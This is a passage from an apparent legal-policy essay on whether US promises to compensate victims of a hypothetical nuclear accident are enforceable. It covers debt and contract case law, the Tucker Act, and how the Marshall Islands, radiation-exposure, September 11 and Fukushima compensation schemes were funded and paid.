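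For victims, the more important question is what counts as "public debt". Section 4 includes "debts incurred for payment of pensions and bounties" for service in putting down the rebellion, words that Hughes left out when he quoted it. So the government can owe public debt to people who never lent it money, though the soldiers had earned their payments by serving. The next sentence, which forbids payment of Confederate debts, uses the wider phrase "debts, obligations and claims". The drafters evidently knew how to describe liabilities other than debts, but they protected only "debt".

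### Who could rely on Perry

A bondholder has the best claim. Suppose the government borrows $42 billion to compensate the neighbours of the imaginary plant. Buyers of the bonds would be lending a definite sum on the credit of the United States, the transaction Hughes described. A later Congress could not lawfully cancel the debt, though it could bar the bondholders from suing to collect it. They would still have better protection than the victims the money was meant to compensate.

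A company with an indemnity contract is also in a strong position, but *Lynch* gives it a better argument than *Perry* does. Hughes's argument from the borrowing power concerns "definite obligations for the payment of money borrowed", and an indemnity involves no loan. The government may owe the company nothing until an accident happens, so the contract is hard to describe as public debt. The company does not need section 4, however, because the Fifth Amendment protects its contract as property. Brandeis left room for Congress to override a contract under some "paramount power", but he said a wish to save money was not enough. The company's main weakness is that Congress can withdraw its consent to be sued.

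It is much harder to say whether Perry protects a victim with an approved award. Once officials have examined a claim and fixed the payment at $500,000, the government owes a known amount to a named person under a law that authorises it. That looks like a debt, and Hughes's phrase "the integrity of the public obligations" seems broad enough to include it. But the veterans whose pensions Congress cut in 1933 were also named people with fixed payments, and Brandeis still classed their pensions as gratuities.

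A victim has a stronger claim if the award was part of an exchange. People who claimed from the original September 11th fund had to give up most of their rights to sue over the attacks. Someone who surrenders a lawsuit against a plant's operator in return for $500,000 has given something of value for the award, much as the soldiers did when they paid premiums for their insurance. A court could reasonably treat such a person as having a contract. A payment that was already due would also be easier to protect than one promised for future years. *Perry* and *Lynch* do not settle either point, and a victim who gave up nothing would have to overcome what Brandeis wrote about gratuities.

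*Perry* offers very little to a victim who has only a statutory pledge. The Price-Anderson pledge creates no debt, and even on Charles's broad reading, section 4 applies only if there is a public debt. The victim could argue that the law took away the right to sue the nuclear industry for losses above the cap and gave the pledge in return. The Supreme Court accepted a version of that argument in *Duke Power*, but as a reason to uphold the cap, and it did not suggest that people living near reactors had made contracts with the United States.

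This last claimant would be in a better position if a statute ordered officials to pay each victim a stated sum, because the government would then owe money under existing law. *Perry* would still give weak protection if Congress repealed the statute before an accident, when no victim had yet suffered a loss or given anything up.

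## When a court will enforce a statutory promise to pay

Whether a court will enforce a promise that does not involve a loan depends largely on the wording. A statement of what Congress intends to do, like the Price-Anderson pledge, gives nobody a claim to money. A benefit that Congress has kept the power to change gives more protection, because officials have to pay it while the law stands. If a statute orders officials to pay a definite sum for a loss, people who have suffered that loss can usually sue for the money. A contract gives the most protection, since the government may owe damages even if Congress later forbids it to perform.

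### Benefits that Congress can change

Ephram Nestor came to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913, and from 1936 to 1955 he and his employers paid Social Security taxes. He had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. In 1954 Congress ended old-age benefits for people deported on certain grounds, including past membership in the party. The government deported Nestor in 1956 and stopped his pension of $55.60 a month.

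In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld the termination of Nestor's Social Security benefits by five votes to four. Congress had reserved the right to alter, amend or repeal any part of the Social Security Act, and the majority thought the programme needed that flexibility. The Court held that the Constitution protected Nestor only against a change with no rational justification at all.

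Even a signed agreement may not be enforceable. States could once choose whether their employees joined Social Security, and they signed agreements that let them leave on two years' notice. In 1983 Congress abolished the right to leave, including for states that had already given notice. California and a group of its public agencies sued, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against them in *Bowen v. POSSE* (1986) because Congress had kept the power to amend the law under which the states had signed. The Court distinguished the right to leave from a debt of the United States, as in *Perry*, and from insurance for which someone had paid a premium, as in *Lynch*.

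Courts also presume that a statute is not a contract. When Congress created Amtrak, the national passenger railway, in 1970, it let private railways pay Amtrak to take over their loss-making passenger trains. Congress later made the railways reimburse Amtrak for free and discounted travel by their employees. The railways argued that this broke a contract with the United States. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Atchison* (1985), saying that a law normally "merely declares a policy to be pursued until the legislature shall ordain otherwise". The railways had contracts with Amtrak but could not show that Congress had meant to bind itself.

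The people who live near the imaginary plant would face the same presumption if they called a compensation statute a contract. They would do better to argue that the statute required a payment that was already due.

### Why the government lost Winstar

When Congress or its officials do make a contract, a later change in the law may not excuse the government from paying. The leading modern case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), which arose from the collapse of many American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in the 1980s. A federal insurer guaranteed their deposits but lacked the money to close all the failing thrifts, so, according to the Court, regulators encouraged healthy thrifts and outside investors to take them over.

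A buyer took on liabilities larger than the assets it received. In return, regulators promised that it could treat the gap as an asset, called goodwill, count it towards the capital reserves the law required, and write it off over many years. Glendale, a California thrift, took over a Florida thrift whose liabilities exceeded its assets by $734 million. Without the regulators' promise, Glendale would have been immediately insolvent by about $460 million.

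In 1989 Congress tightened the capital rules and severely restricted the use of goodwill. Glendale and two other thrifts that had relied on the promise fell short of their required reserves. Regulators seized the other two, and Glendale survived by raising private money. All three sued for breach of contract.

The government relied partly on the unmistakability doctrine, under which a contract limits the state's power to make law only if it does so in unmistakable terms. Justice David Souter, writing for four justices, answered that the thrifts wanted only compensation for the change, which left Congress free to regulate them however it liked. He compared the promise to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's example of a promise that it will rain tomorrow, in which a person who cannot control the weather agrees to pay if it does not rain.

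The government also invoked the sovereign-acts doctrine, which excuses it from a contract when a public and general law incidentally prevents performance. In the standard example, a man who had bought silk from the government could not recover the money he lost when a federal freight embargo delayed delivery. Souter thought the 1989 act was different because much of its effect was to release the government from its own promises. Even if the act had been general enough, he added, the doctrine would not have excused the government, because everyone knew when they signed that the capital rules might change, and the government had taken on that risk.

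Three more justices, led by Antonin Scalia, agreed that the government was liable. Scalia thought the unmistakability doctrine did apply but the promise was clear enough to satisfy it. Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented.

*Winstar* largely removes the objection that one Congress cannot bind the next from contracts of this kind, because the later Congress can still change the law as long as the government pays for the change. The courts took years to settle the amount. A trial judge awarded Glendale $909 million in 1999, but an appeals court rejected that figure, and the award that survived in 2004 was about $381 million. A pledge to pay households a stated sum would avoid most of the dispute over the amount.

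The regulators had made promises because they were short of cash, which is also a common reason for unfunded pledges to victims. But each thrift had negotiated with the regulators and taken on enormous debts in exchange for their promises. The health insurers in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* won on the words of a statute, so their case is a better guide for people who have no contract.

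### What "shall pay" meant for the insurers

The law set each insurer's payment by formula. If a plan did worse than expected, the government owed it half of the loss between 3 and 8 percentage points and 80 percent of any loss above 8 points. A $100 million plan that lost $12 million more than expected could therefore claim $5.7 million. Congress put no limit on the total, and its budget office had not estimated the cost when the law passed.

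The government admitted that the words appeared to create a debt, but argued that the debt depended on Congress later providing the money. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected this argument. The law's provisions on the programme used "shall" three times, while neighbouring sections used "may" where Congress wanted officials to have a choice. Elsewhere in the same act, Congress had made payments "subject to the availability of appropriations" or capped them in dollars, but it did neither for this programme. The Anti-Deficiency Act reinforces the rule that officials may not spend without an appropriation, but that rule did not stop Congress itself from creating a debt.

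The harder issue was whether Congress had cancelled the debt by adding sentences to three annual spending bills. Courts are reluctant to find that one law has silently repealed another, especially when the later law is a spending bill. Sotomayor relied on the case of John Mercer Langston, the American minister to Haiti in the 1880s. A statute set his salary at $7,500 a year, but Congress later appropriated less. The Court ruled in 1886 that the government still owed him the difference.

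Congress can cancel a debt through a spending bill if it uses clearer words than it did in the insurers' case. Justice Sotomayor reviewed the earlier cases to show how they differed from this one.

| Words in the later spending law | Case | Effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller sum, without further explanation | *Langston* (1886) | The government still owed the rest |
| No funds "made available by this Act" | *Maine Community* (2020) | The government still owed the full amount |
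| A smaller sum "in full compensation" | *Fisher* (1883) | The smaller sum replaced the original |
| Payment "hereby suspended", with no money from "this or any other Act" | *Dickerson* (1940) | No debt arose while the suspension lasted |
| Future pay rises "shall not take effect" | *Will* (1980) | No debt arose if Congress acted before the rise began |

The insurers' rider referred only to "this Act", although Congress had used the wider phrase "this or any other Act" elsewhere in the same spending bills. Members had also introduced separate bills to limit the payments to what profitable insurers contributed, but Congress had not passed them. The difference in wording may look like a technicality, and a legislator who voted for the rider might reasonably have thought it settled the matter. But under the presumption against silent repeal, legislators who want to cancel a promise must say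 so openly.

Even so, Congress could have stopped the debt from arising in future years with clear words in a spending bill. The timing also helped the insurers, because the government had already begun to incur each year's debt before Congress passed the rider.

### Where to sue and where the money comes from

The insurers still needed a court that could award them money. The Tucker Act of 1887 allows many lawsuits for money against the federal government in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court in Washington. It covers claims based on the Constitution, a statute, a regulation or a contract, but not ordinary claims for wrongful injury. The Act does not itself create a right to payment, so a claimant has to find one in another law.

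A statute qualifies if it "can fairly be interpreted as mandating compensation" by the government. Sotomayor found that the insurers' law easily passed. It required officials to pay, and it compensated people for losses they had already suffered, which courts treat differently from a subsidy for future spending. An appeals court has read "may" as a sign that officials have a choice, so a statute under which a secretary "may compensate" victims would probably fail.

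A duty to pay victims for proven losses should fit well within this group of statutes, because the Supreme Court has described them as compensation for "past injuries or labors". A future court could still distinguish the victims from the insurers, who Justice Sotomayor said had provided services in reliance on an unambiguous promise. But the test does not require claimants to have provided a service.

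A claimant cannot use the Tucker Act, however, if the statute promising payment has its own system of remedies, or if the claim belongs under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful decisions by federal agencies. A compensation programme with its own appeals tribunal might therefore prevent victims from suing in the Court of Federal Claims.

Justice Samuel Alito, the only dissenter, accepted for the sake of argument that the government owed the money, but objected that no law expressly allowed the insurers to sue for it. The Court had recently refused to infer a right to sue from other statutes that did not mention one, and Alito saw no good reason to be more generous when billions of dollars of public money were at stake. He traced the Tucker Act test to a lower court's opinion that had not explained it. He also warned that many other statutes contained the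 phrase "shall pay" and called the result "a massive bailout" for companies that had taken a calculated risk. He would have heard further argument before deciding.

Sotomayor replied that an order to pay would mean little if nobody could enforce it, and that people whose property the government takes sue under the Tucker Act even though the Constitution does not expressly let them. She also thought few statutes would raise the problem, because Congress usually limits its promises to pay. Long practice supports her answer, but Alito's complaint about inconsistency is fair. A drafter could remove the doubt by writing a right to sue into the statute.

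A judgment would have been much less useful without the Judgment Fund, the permanent appropriation for court awards. Because a separate law provides the fund's money, the limits in the annual spending bills no longer blocked payment once an insurer had a final judgment.

Claimants under the Tucker Act have six years to sue. That is long enough for an insurer with an annual account, but the limit could bar a claim by someone who develops cancer fifteen years after an accident. A statute could avoid this by making payment due at diagnosis.

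### Paying for a broken promise about nuclear waste

The Judgment Fund also pays for one of the American government's longest-running breaches of contract. In 1982 Congress decided that the Energy Department should permanently dispose of spent fuel from nuclear power plants. Exchange Monitor reports that the department signed standard contracts with the fuel's owners. The companies paid fees, and the department was to start collecting the fuel by the end of January 1998. The department still has nowhere to put the fuel. Almost 100,000 metric tons remain at the companies' sites, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy (2026).

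The companies have sued for the cost of storing the fuel themselves. Cawley (2009) told the House Budget Committee that the government had paid them $565 million and expected to owe more than $12 billion if it began taking the waste by 2020. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019) reported that the government had paid $5.3 billion in settlements and $2.1 billion in court judgments by the end of September 2018.

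By the time of a 2024 audit, payments had reached about $11.1 billion. The department's inspector general put the remaining liability at $37.6 billion to $44.5 billion, according to *US Spent Fuel Storage Liability Increases While Other Countries Develop Geologic Repositories* (2024), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. If that estimate is right, the breach will cost $48.7 billion to $55.6 billion in total.

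The government has paid large sums for decades, under presidents and Congresses that disagreed about where the waste should go, and no one had to persuade legislators to vote for the payments. This is strong evidence for the value of a contract backed by a permanent appropriation, although the companies also had the money and lawyers to keep suing. In April 2026, Connecticut Yankee, which owns the spent fuel from a closed plant, asked a judge for a sixth round of damages (Lotshaw, 2026, *Nuclear Co. Seeks More Damages For DOE Disposal Delays*). A family with a contaminated house would struggle to sue that many times.

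The department has also responded by changing the terms it offers. According to Nuclear News' *Amended DOE standard contract reduces SNF responsibility, report says* (2026), the energy researchers Matt Bowen and Rama Ponangi concluded that an amended contract for new reactors may reduce the government's liability but gives "little to no assurance" that the government will ever take the fuel. Owners of existing fuel keep their old contracts, but a company that wants to build a new reactor can read the weaker terms before building.

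### Repeal before the loss

Congress could have repealed the insurers' law with little legal difficulty before the insurers sold any plans. In *Dickerson*, for example, Congress had promised soldiers a bonus for re-enlisting but suspended it for the coming year. A soldier who re-enlisted that year had no claim, even though the law creating the bonus was still on the books.

*Will* concerned pay rises for federal judges. Congress could block rises that had not yet begun, but it acted too late in two of the four years, and the Court held those cuts unconstitutional. The Constitution specifically forbids reducing federal judges' pay. It has no equivalent clause for disaster victims, although they could argue that money already due to them was their property.

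How long Congress could safely wait to repeal a promise to victims would depend on which event made the government owe them money. If the government owed each person a sum as soon as an accident destroyed their home, Congress could safely repeal the duty until the accident happened. If the government owed the money only after an official had approved a claim, Congress might also have months or years after the accident to repeal it. Courts presume that a repeal does not cancel existing debts, but Congress can try to overcome the presumption with explicit words.

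A contract signed before the accident would narrow that opening, but Congress could still withdraw the government's consent to be sued, as it did with holders of gold bonds.

### When officials hold the money back

Officials cannot cancel a statutory debt by refusing to pay it, but they can make collecting it slow and expensive. Two Supreme Court orders in 2025 made it easier for officials to obstruct collection in this way, at least where the money comes from a federal grant.

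In February 2025, the Department of Education cancelled 104 of 109 grants for training teachers, using almost identical letters. Eight states sued in a federal district court in Massachusetts, and the judge temporarily ordered the department to keep paying. In *Department of Education v. California* (2025), the Supreme Court suspended that order by five votes to four. The majority thought the states were probably trying to enforce a contract to pay money, so their case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. It also said the states could keep their programmes running in the meantime and recover the money if they won.

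Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, called this reasoning "at the least under-developed, and very possibly wrong". She noted that the government had not defended the legality of the cancellations and that the states had already had to cut back their training. Her point about delay would apply more strongly to disaster victims, who may need the money for rent or treatment.

In August 2025 the Supreme Court considered the cancellation of hundreds of millions of dollars in medical research grants by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Four justices would have let the cancellations stand for the time being, and four would have left the lower court's order against them in place. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote in *NIH v. American Public Health Association*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Litigation Over the Trump Administration's Grant Terminations* (2026),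 she thought that researchers could challenge the agency's general policy in a district court but had to seek their grant money in the Court of Federal Claims.

This division may force claimants to bring one lawsuit after the other, because another statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a case while a different court is considering a claim based on substantially the same facts. The Court of Federal Claims can award damages, but it cannot order the government to keep funding a grant or protect the money while a case continues, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

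Both orders were preliminary, and lower courts were still working out their effect in 2026. The parties in the NIH case had settled, with the government agreeing to review some of the applications under its normal rules. In the teacher-training case, the district judge had dismissed the claims for money already cancelled but kept those about future policy. But Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026) reported in July that an Illinois federal court had kept a challenge to other grant terminations.

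Researchers at the University of California had more success with a constitutional argument. In May 2026 an appeals court found that cancelling grants because they concerned diversity probably violated the First Amendment, and it left in place an order against those cuts. But it lifted the protection for grants that the government had ended by form letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anti-DEI UC Research Grant Cuts Are Likely Unconstitutional* (2026). CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026) reported that on November 16 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal. The ruling therefore stands, but it does not settle the law for the rest of the country.

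These cases do not threaten claims like the insurers', which were filed in the Court of Federal Claims from the start. They would matter more to a victim entitled to monthly medical payments, who could sue for missed payments but might struggle to find a court that could order the government to resume paying.

People who are only waiting for officials to spend an appropriation have even less protection. The pocket rescission of September 2026 affected health, education and other programmes, according to Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). The House was out of session until after the November election, which left Congress almost no chance to act before the money expired. Freking reported that John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, expected the courts to have the final word, and that Democrats were trying to tighten the next spending bills.

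Getting a court to decide such a dispute can be difficult. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) describes the law on public spending as often exempt from judicial review. A person is in a much better position if a statute provides that the government "shall pay" them a definite sum, because the debt survives when the year's appropriation expires. But the government can still delay payment for years, as it did with the insurers.

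### One pledge written four ways

The same pledge to the imaginary plant's neighbours could give them no claim, a contract, or something in between, depending on how Congress wrote it.

| Type of promise | Possible wording | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | "Congress will take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate people harmed by an accident at the plant." | Nobody |
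| Changeable benefit | "A person harmed by an accident at the plant is entitled to the monthly benefit in the schedule, which Congress may change or end." | A victim whom officials wrongly refuse while the benefit exists |
| Duty to pay | "The Secretary shall pay each person harmed by an accident at the plant the full amount of any proven loss that the operator does not pay." | Any victim with a proven loss, unless Congress repealed the duty before the money fell due |
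| Contract | "In return for $10 a year, the United States promises this household $500,000 if an accident at the plant destroys its home, and will pay the same sum in damages if a later law forbids payment." | Each household that signed and lost its home, even after a repeal |

A statutory duty to pay would protect the most people, including visitors and families who had just moved to the area. A contract would be harder for Congress to escape, but a family could sue under it only if they had signed before the accident.

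## How governments have kept earlier promises to victims

Unlike the health insurers and the owners of spent nuclear fuel, disaster victims usually depend on a scheme that legislators fund and officials run. Four such schemes, covering nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, radiation exposure inside the United States, the attacks of September 11, and the Fukushima accident, are old enough to judge. In the three American schemes, Congress made its promise after the harm, to people it could at least roughly identify, whereas Japan made its promise before the accident, as a compensation pledge does.

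### The Marshall Islands settlement

Between 1946 and 1958 the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests at Bikini and Enewetak, two atolls in the Marshall Islands, which it then administered. In the 1980s islanders sued in American courts for more than $5 billion. The Compact of Free Association, the 1986 agreement that set out relations between the United States and the newly self-governing islands, ended those lawsuits by removing the courts' power to hear the claims. The United States put $150 million into a fund, which the islands' government accepted on its citizens' behalf as a full settlement. A new Nuclear Claims Tribunal would decide what each person's injuries and land were worth.

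The negotiators expected the fund to earn $270 million over fifteen years. They earmarked most of that for four atolls and for health care, which left $45.75 million for the tribunal's awards, but they didn't limit how much it could award. In 1992, GAO's *Marshall Islands* warned that some awards might still be partly unpaid in 2001. The tribunal went on to award more than $91 million for injuries and $2.3 billion for damage to property, and the fund was empty by 2009, according to Briscoe (2025). People with injury awards received most of their money, but landowners received less than 1 percent of theirs.

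The 1986 settlement also contained a clause much like the Price-Anderson pledge. It let the islands ask Congress for more money if damage came to light that nobody could reasonably have identified in 1986 and that made the settlement "manifestly inadequate", but it did not commit Congress to appropriate anything.

The Marshall Islands' government made such a request in September 2000. Redhead, Bearden and colleagues (2005) reported in *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress* that the United States estimated it had already spent $531 million on compensation and assistance related to the tests. In January 2005 the Bush administration told Congress that the request did not meet the clause's conditions. Congress held hearings but never voted money for the unpaid awards.

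In 1988 a federal appeals court refused to hear islanders' challenge to the settlement, partly because it was only speculation that the fund would prove too small. After the fund did prove too small, the people of Bikini and Enewetak sued again. The Justice Department asked the Court of Federal Claims to dismiss their cases. American officials maintained that the 1986 agreement had already provided full and final compensation, according to RNZ's *Nuclear Claims Tribunal awards compensation to Marshalls atoll*. The judge dismissed the lawsuits in 2007 because the settlement barred them. An appeals court agreed in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

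In 2024 Congress approved a new twenty-year economic agreement with the Marshall Islands worth about $2.3 billion. It includes $700 million for a trust fund, partly meant for communities that the tests affected. The total is close to the value of the property awards, but the money pays for schools, clinics and government services across the country. The United States still regards the 1986 settlement as final, so the new agreement does not strengthen a Bikini landowner's claim to an unpaid award.

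### Approved claims and empty funds

Americans who lived downwind of the Nevada Test Site, known as downwinders, began suing the government over their cancers in the 1970s. In 1984 a federal judge in Utah ruled for the plaintiffs in ten of 24 test cases. An appeals court reversed the decision three years later, ruling that nobody could sue the government over policy choices such as how officials ran the tests, and the victims then turned to Congress.

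The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 contained a formal apology and offered $50,000 to people with certain cancers who had lived downwind of nuclear tests and $100,000 to uranium miners who had become ill. The act ordered the Attorney General to pay eligible claims, but only from money available in a trust fund. If the fund was empty, an approved claimant had no clear right to money from the rest of the Treasury.

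Congress put just over $200 million into the radiation compensation fund in its first two years, then left officials to pay claims from the balance, according to GAO's *Radiation Exposure Compensation* (2003). For fiscal year 2000 it added $3.2 million. In July 2000 it extended the programme to uranium mill workers, ore transporters and more downwinders, and required officials to pay each claim within six weeks of approving it, but did not provide the extra money these changes required.

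Officials kept approving claims after the money ran out. Instead of a cheque, they sent a letter that claimants and senators called an IOU. A 2001 Department of Justice press release, *Radiation Compensation Program Focus of Meeting in Grants*, cited "a funding shortage" and reported more than 3,000 new claims in about ten months. According to the department's budget papers, it could not pay 232 approved claims worth $19.6 million in fiscal year 2000. Congress appropriated $10.8 million for the following year, while officials expected to approve claims worth up to $70.4 million.

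Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico complained that for over a year people had received "nothing more than a fiveline IOU" (*Requiem for RECA*, Cibola Citizen). By July 2001 the IOUs totaled $31.8 million (*Uranium Miners to Get Compensation Checks*, EHS Today, 2001). Congress then provided whatever money was needed to pay approved claims, but only until the end of September. Officials paid out $107.9 million that year, ten times what Congress had first appropriated.

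Congress next tried mandatory funding, which reaches a programme each year without a new vote. It set aside $655 million for 2002 to 2011, with a ceiling for each year. The first year's $172 million ran out three weeks before the year ended. Congress's budget office expected a shortfall of $78 million over the decade, and the Justice Department expected one of $107 million. Removing the annual vote had not solved the problem, because legislators had still guessed the amount in advance. Congress later replaced the ceilings with open-ended funding.

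After that the programme paid claims reliably, but the act had an expiry date. In March 2024 the Senate voted 69 to 30 to extend and enlarge it. The House never voted on the bill, and the programme closed to new claims that June. The effect was close to a repeal, because an expiry date lets one chamber end a promise by not voting on an extension. The House could also stop a compensation plan under Price-Anderson by not voting on it.

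Congress revived the programme on better terms in July 2025, as part of a large budget law. Downwinders now receive $100,000. The law covers people in New Mexico who lived near the first atomic test, which took place eighty years earlier, and people in Missouri and three other states who lived near nuclear waste from the wartime bomb project. The Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 officials had approved 51,994 claims worth about $3.4 billion since the programme began, and another 41,152 were waiting for a decision. The government set aside about $2.18 billion for fiscal year 2026 alone, according to OpenOMB's *Payment to Radiation Exposure Compensation Trust Fund*.

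The payments have still lost value because they do not rise with prices, which are about 2.4 times what they were in 1990. A downwinder would need roughly $120,000 today to match the original $50,000. Uranium workers still get the $100,000 that Congress first set, although since 2000 another programme has given them a further $50,000 and medical care. The authority to pay claims ends again on December 31, 2027. Stone (2025) argues that these expiry dates repeatedly leave survivors and their families in uncertainty.

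### Three versions of the September 11 fund

Congress created the first September 11th Victim Compensation Fund eleven days after the attacks and appropriated "such sums as may be necessary". Claimants gave up most of their rights to sue, so the fund also protected the airlines. It awarded $7.049 billion to 5,560 claimants, an average of about $1.27 million (Szymendera 2024, *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)*). The fund finished its work in June 2004, less than three years after the attacks, and none of the other schemes paid such large sums so quickly.

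But the fund stopped taking claims in December 2003, and many of the people who had cleared the rubble fell ill later. They had no federal fund to apply to until this one reopened in October 2011, with a ceiling of $2.775 billion. In 2015 Congress raised the ceiling to $7.375 billion and told the special master, who runs the fund, to change the rules if the money looked likely to run out. That instruction led to the cuts of 2019.

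Rupa Bhattacharyya, special master of the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, told a House committee that the fund would need $11.991 billion to pay every claim due by the end of 2020 (*September 11th Victim Compensation Fund Special Master Rupa Bhattacharyya Testifies*). She had considered paying claims in full until the money ran out, but that would have left the last claimants, including some of the sickest, with nothing. She chose percentage cuts for everyone instead, with the deepest cuts for those who had applied last.

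Claimants could lose a larger share of their payment than the announced percentage. The fund applied the cut to the calculated loss, and the law still required it to subtract other benefits, such as disability payments and life insurance, in full. Someone with a calculated loss of $300,000 and $100,000 of other benefits would have received $200,000 before the cuts, $50,000 after a 50 percent cut, and nothing after a 70 percent cut.

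The law that rescued the fund in July 2019 restored the open-ended formula of 2001. The fund's money has no yearly expiry date, so a president could not use a pocket rescission to make it lapse. By the end of 2025 the reopened fund had awarded $16.88 billion to about 71,500 people, including $1.84 billion that year, according to the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Claimants with complete paperwork were waiting about 16 months for a decision. If Congress had kept the fund open but added only the $4.6 billion it lacked in 2019, the money would have run out during 2023.

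Forecasts of illness were far too low. In 2015 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a fund open until 2025 would make awards on between 2,500 and 10,000 cancer claims. By the end of 2025, the fund had made awards to more than 43,000 people with cancer. Doctors were still learning how the dust affected health, and many people did not know they could apply. Any legislature that fixes a sum in advance for an unfamiliar kind of harm risks a similar mistake.

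Congress funded a separate health programme for the same victims less generously. The programme pays for the monitoring and treatment of more than 135,000 people and runs until 2090, but its funding is capped each year. Its spending has exceeded its yearly funding since 2017, as Szymendera (2024) explains in *The World Trade Center Health Program (WTCHP)*. Officials first used up savings from earlier years. Congress then added $1 billion in 2022 and a further $676 million in 2023, about a third of which was reserved for people who had responded at the Pentagon and in Pennsylvania.

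In December 2024 US legislators dropped a longer-term funding solution for the World Trade Center Health Program from a budget deal, according to CBS News' *World Trade Center Health Program funding suffers setback*. They passed one in February 2026, tying annual funding to the number of people enrolled, according to the CDC's *Program Laws*. In *2025-2026 Budget Shortfall*, the advocacy group 9/11 Health Watch expects this to secure the programme until 2040, though it is due to run until 2090.

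Providing enough money by law has not guaranteed that the World Trade Center Health Program runs smoothly. In August 2026 New York legislators were pressing the administration to fill empty posts at the programme (Figueroa Hernandez, 2026, *Lawmakers push for action on WTC Health Program vacancies*). The following month officials confirmed that the programme's research would be fully funded, after an earlier warning that it could lose $13 million (Figueroa Hernandez, 2026, *9/11 health research program will be fully funded, officials say*).

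### How Japan carried out its pledge

Japan's nuclear compensation law of 1961 makes plant operators liable for all the damage an accident causes, without proof of fault and without a cap. Operators must hold insurance or similar cover, which in 2011 was ¥120 billion (about $1.5 billion) for a plant the size of Fukushima Daiichi. If the damage exceeds that amount, the state "shall" give the operator the aid it needs to pay, but only when the government considers aid necessary, and within limits set by the Diet, Japan's parliament.

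The clause was deliberately vague. In 1959, a government committee under the jurist Sakae Wagatsuma had recommended that the state compensate victims for losses above the operator's cover. The finance ministry objected to an open-ended liability, and the final law promised "aid" instead. Like the Price-Anderson pledge, it left the amount and the method to later legislators. But Japanese victims, unlike those covered by Price-Anderson, kept a legal claim against the company for their whole loss.

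On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the plant's cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. More than 100,000 people left their homes. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could not pay everyone it owed. The 1961 law excused operators after an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government decided that this one did not qualify. Within two months, TEPCO began making provisional payments of ¥1 million to each evacuated household, or ¥750,000 to people living alone. In early August, the Diet passed a law to carry out the pledge.

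That law created a public body now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation. The government gives it special bonds, which it can exchange for cash as needed. The corporation passes the cash to TEPCO, which pays the victims. All Japanese companies with nuclear plants pay the corporation an annual contribution, and TEPCO pays an additional one out of its profits. The corporation hands this money to the treasury until the state has recovered what it advanced. In 2012 the corporation also bought a majority of TEPCO's voting shares for ¥1 trillion.

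The government could issue more bonds as claims grew, so the Diet did not have to guess the final cost at the start. The bond limit rose from ¥5 trillion in the first year to ¥13.5 trillion, and in December 2023 the government decided to raise it to ¥15.4 trillion. By 2024 TEPCO had paid more than ¥11 trillion in compensation, including some of the cost of decontaminating land.

In December 2023, the government estimated the total cost of the accident at ¥23.4 trillion, or about $160 billion at the time.

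| Cost | Estimate, December 2023 | Who is meant to bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to victims | ¥9.2 trillion | TEPCO, other nuclear companies and electricity customers |
| Decommissioning the plant | ¥8.0 trillion | TEPCO |
| Decontamination of land | ¥4.0 trillion | The state, from a future sale of its TEPCO shares |
| Storage of contaminated soil | ¥2.2 trillion | The state, from energy taxes |

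Electricity customers pay much of the compensation, because the companies can include their contributions in their prices. Since 2020 customers have also been paying toward a further ¥2.4 trillion through grid charges, even if their company never owned a reactor. These charges are spread over forty years, so some of the people paying them will have been born after the accident. The government justified the charges by arguing that earlier customers should have been paying into a reserve since the 1960s. Taxpayers bear the interest on the state's advances. In 2018 Japan's Board of Audit estimated that this interest could reach ¥218 billion and that repayment of the advances could last until 2051.

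Despite these totals, many victims were paid slowly and incompletely. TEPCO's first full claim form was about 60 pages long, with 150 pages of instructions. People who had left areas outside the official evacuation zones were offered much less, typically ¥80,000 for an adult and ¥400,000 for a child or a pregnant woman. In 2018 mediation on behalf of about 15,000 people from the town of Namie collapsed after TEPCO repeatedly refused the mediators' proposal. Some evacuees won larger sums from TEPCO in court. But in June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable to them for failing to regulate the company properly, so they can collect only from TEPCO.

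Powerful interests besides the victims also benefited from keeping TEPCO solvent. If it had gone bankrupt, its bondholders would by law have ranked ahead of the people it owed compensation, and its banks would have lost large sums. TEPCO also supplied electricity to Tokyo. By paying the victims through TEPCO, the government addressed all of these concerns.

### What separated prompt payment from shortfall

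| Scheme | Promise and legal form | Funding | Paid | Delay | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | Settlement between governments, with a right to ask for more | Fixed sum of $150 million | Most injury awards, under 1 percent of $2.3 billion in property awards | Nearly 30 years from the last test to the settlement; most property awards still unpaid | Courts closed, no appropriation, shrinkage |
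| US radiation exposure | Statute ordering payment from a trust fund | Yearly votes, then fixed yearly sums, now open-ended | About $3.4 billion approved by August 2026 | 28 years or more before the law; over a year for some approved claims | Courts closed, no appropriation, shrinkage, expiry |
| September 11 | Statute, in exchange for most rights to sue | Open-ended, then capped, then open-ended until 2092 | $7.0 billion from the first fund, $16.9 billion from the second by the end of 2025 | Under 3 years for the first fund; up to 8 years without a fund for people who fell ill later | Shrinkage in 2019, since reversed |
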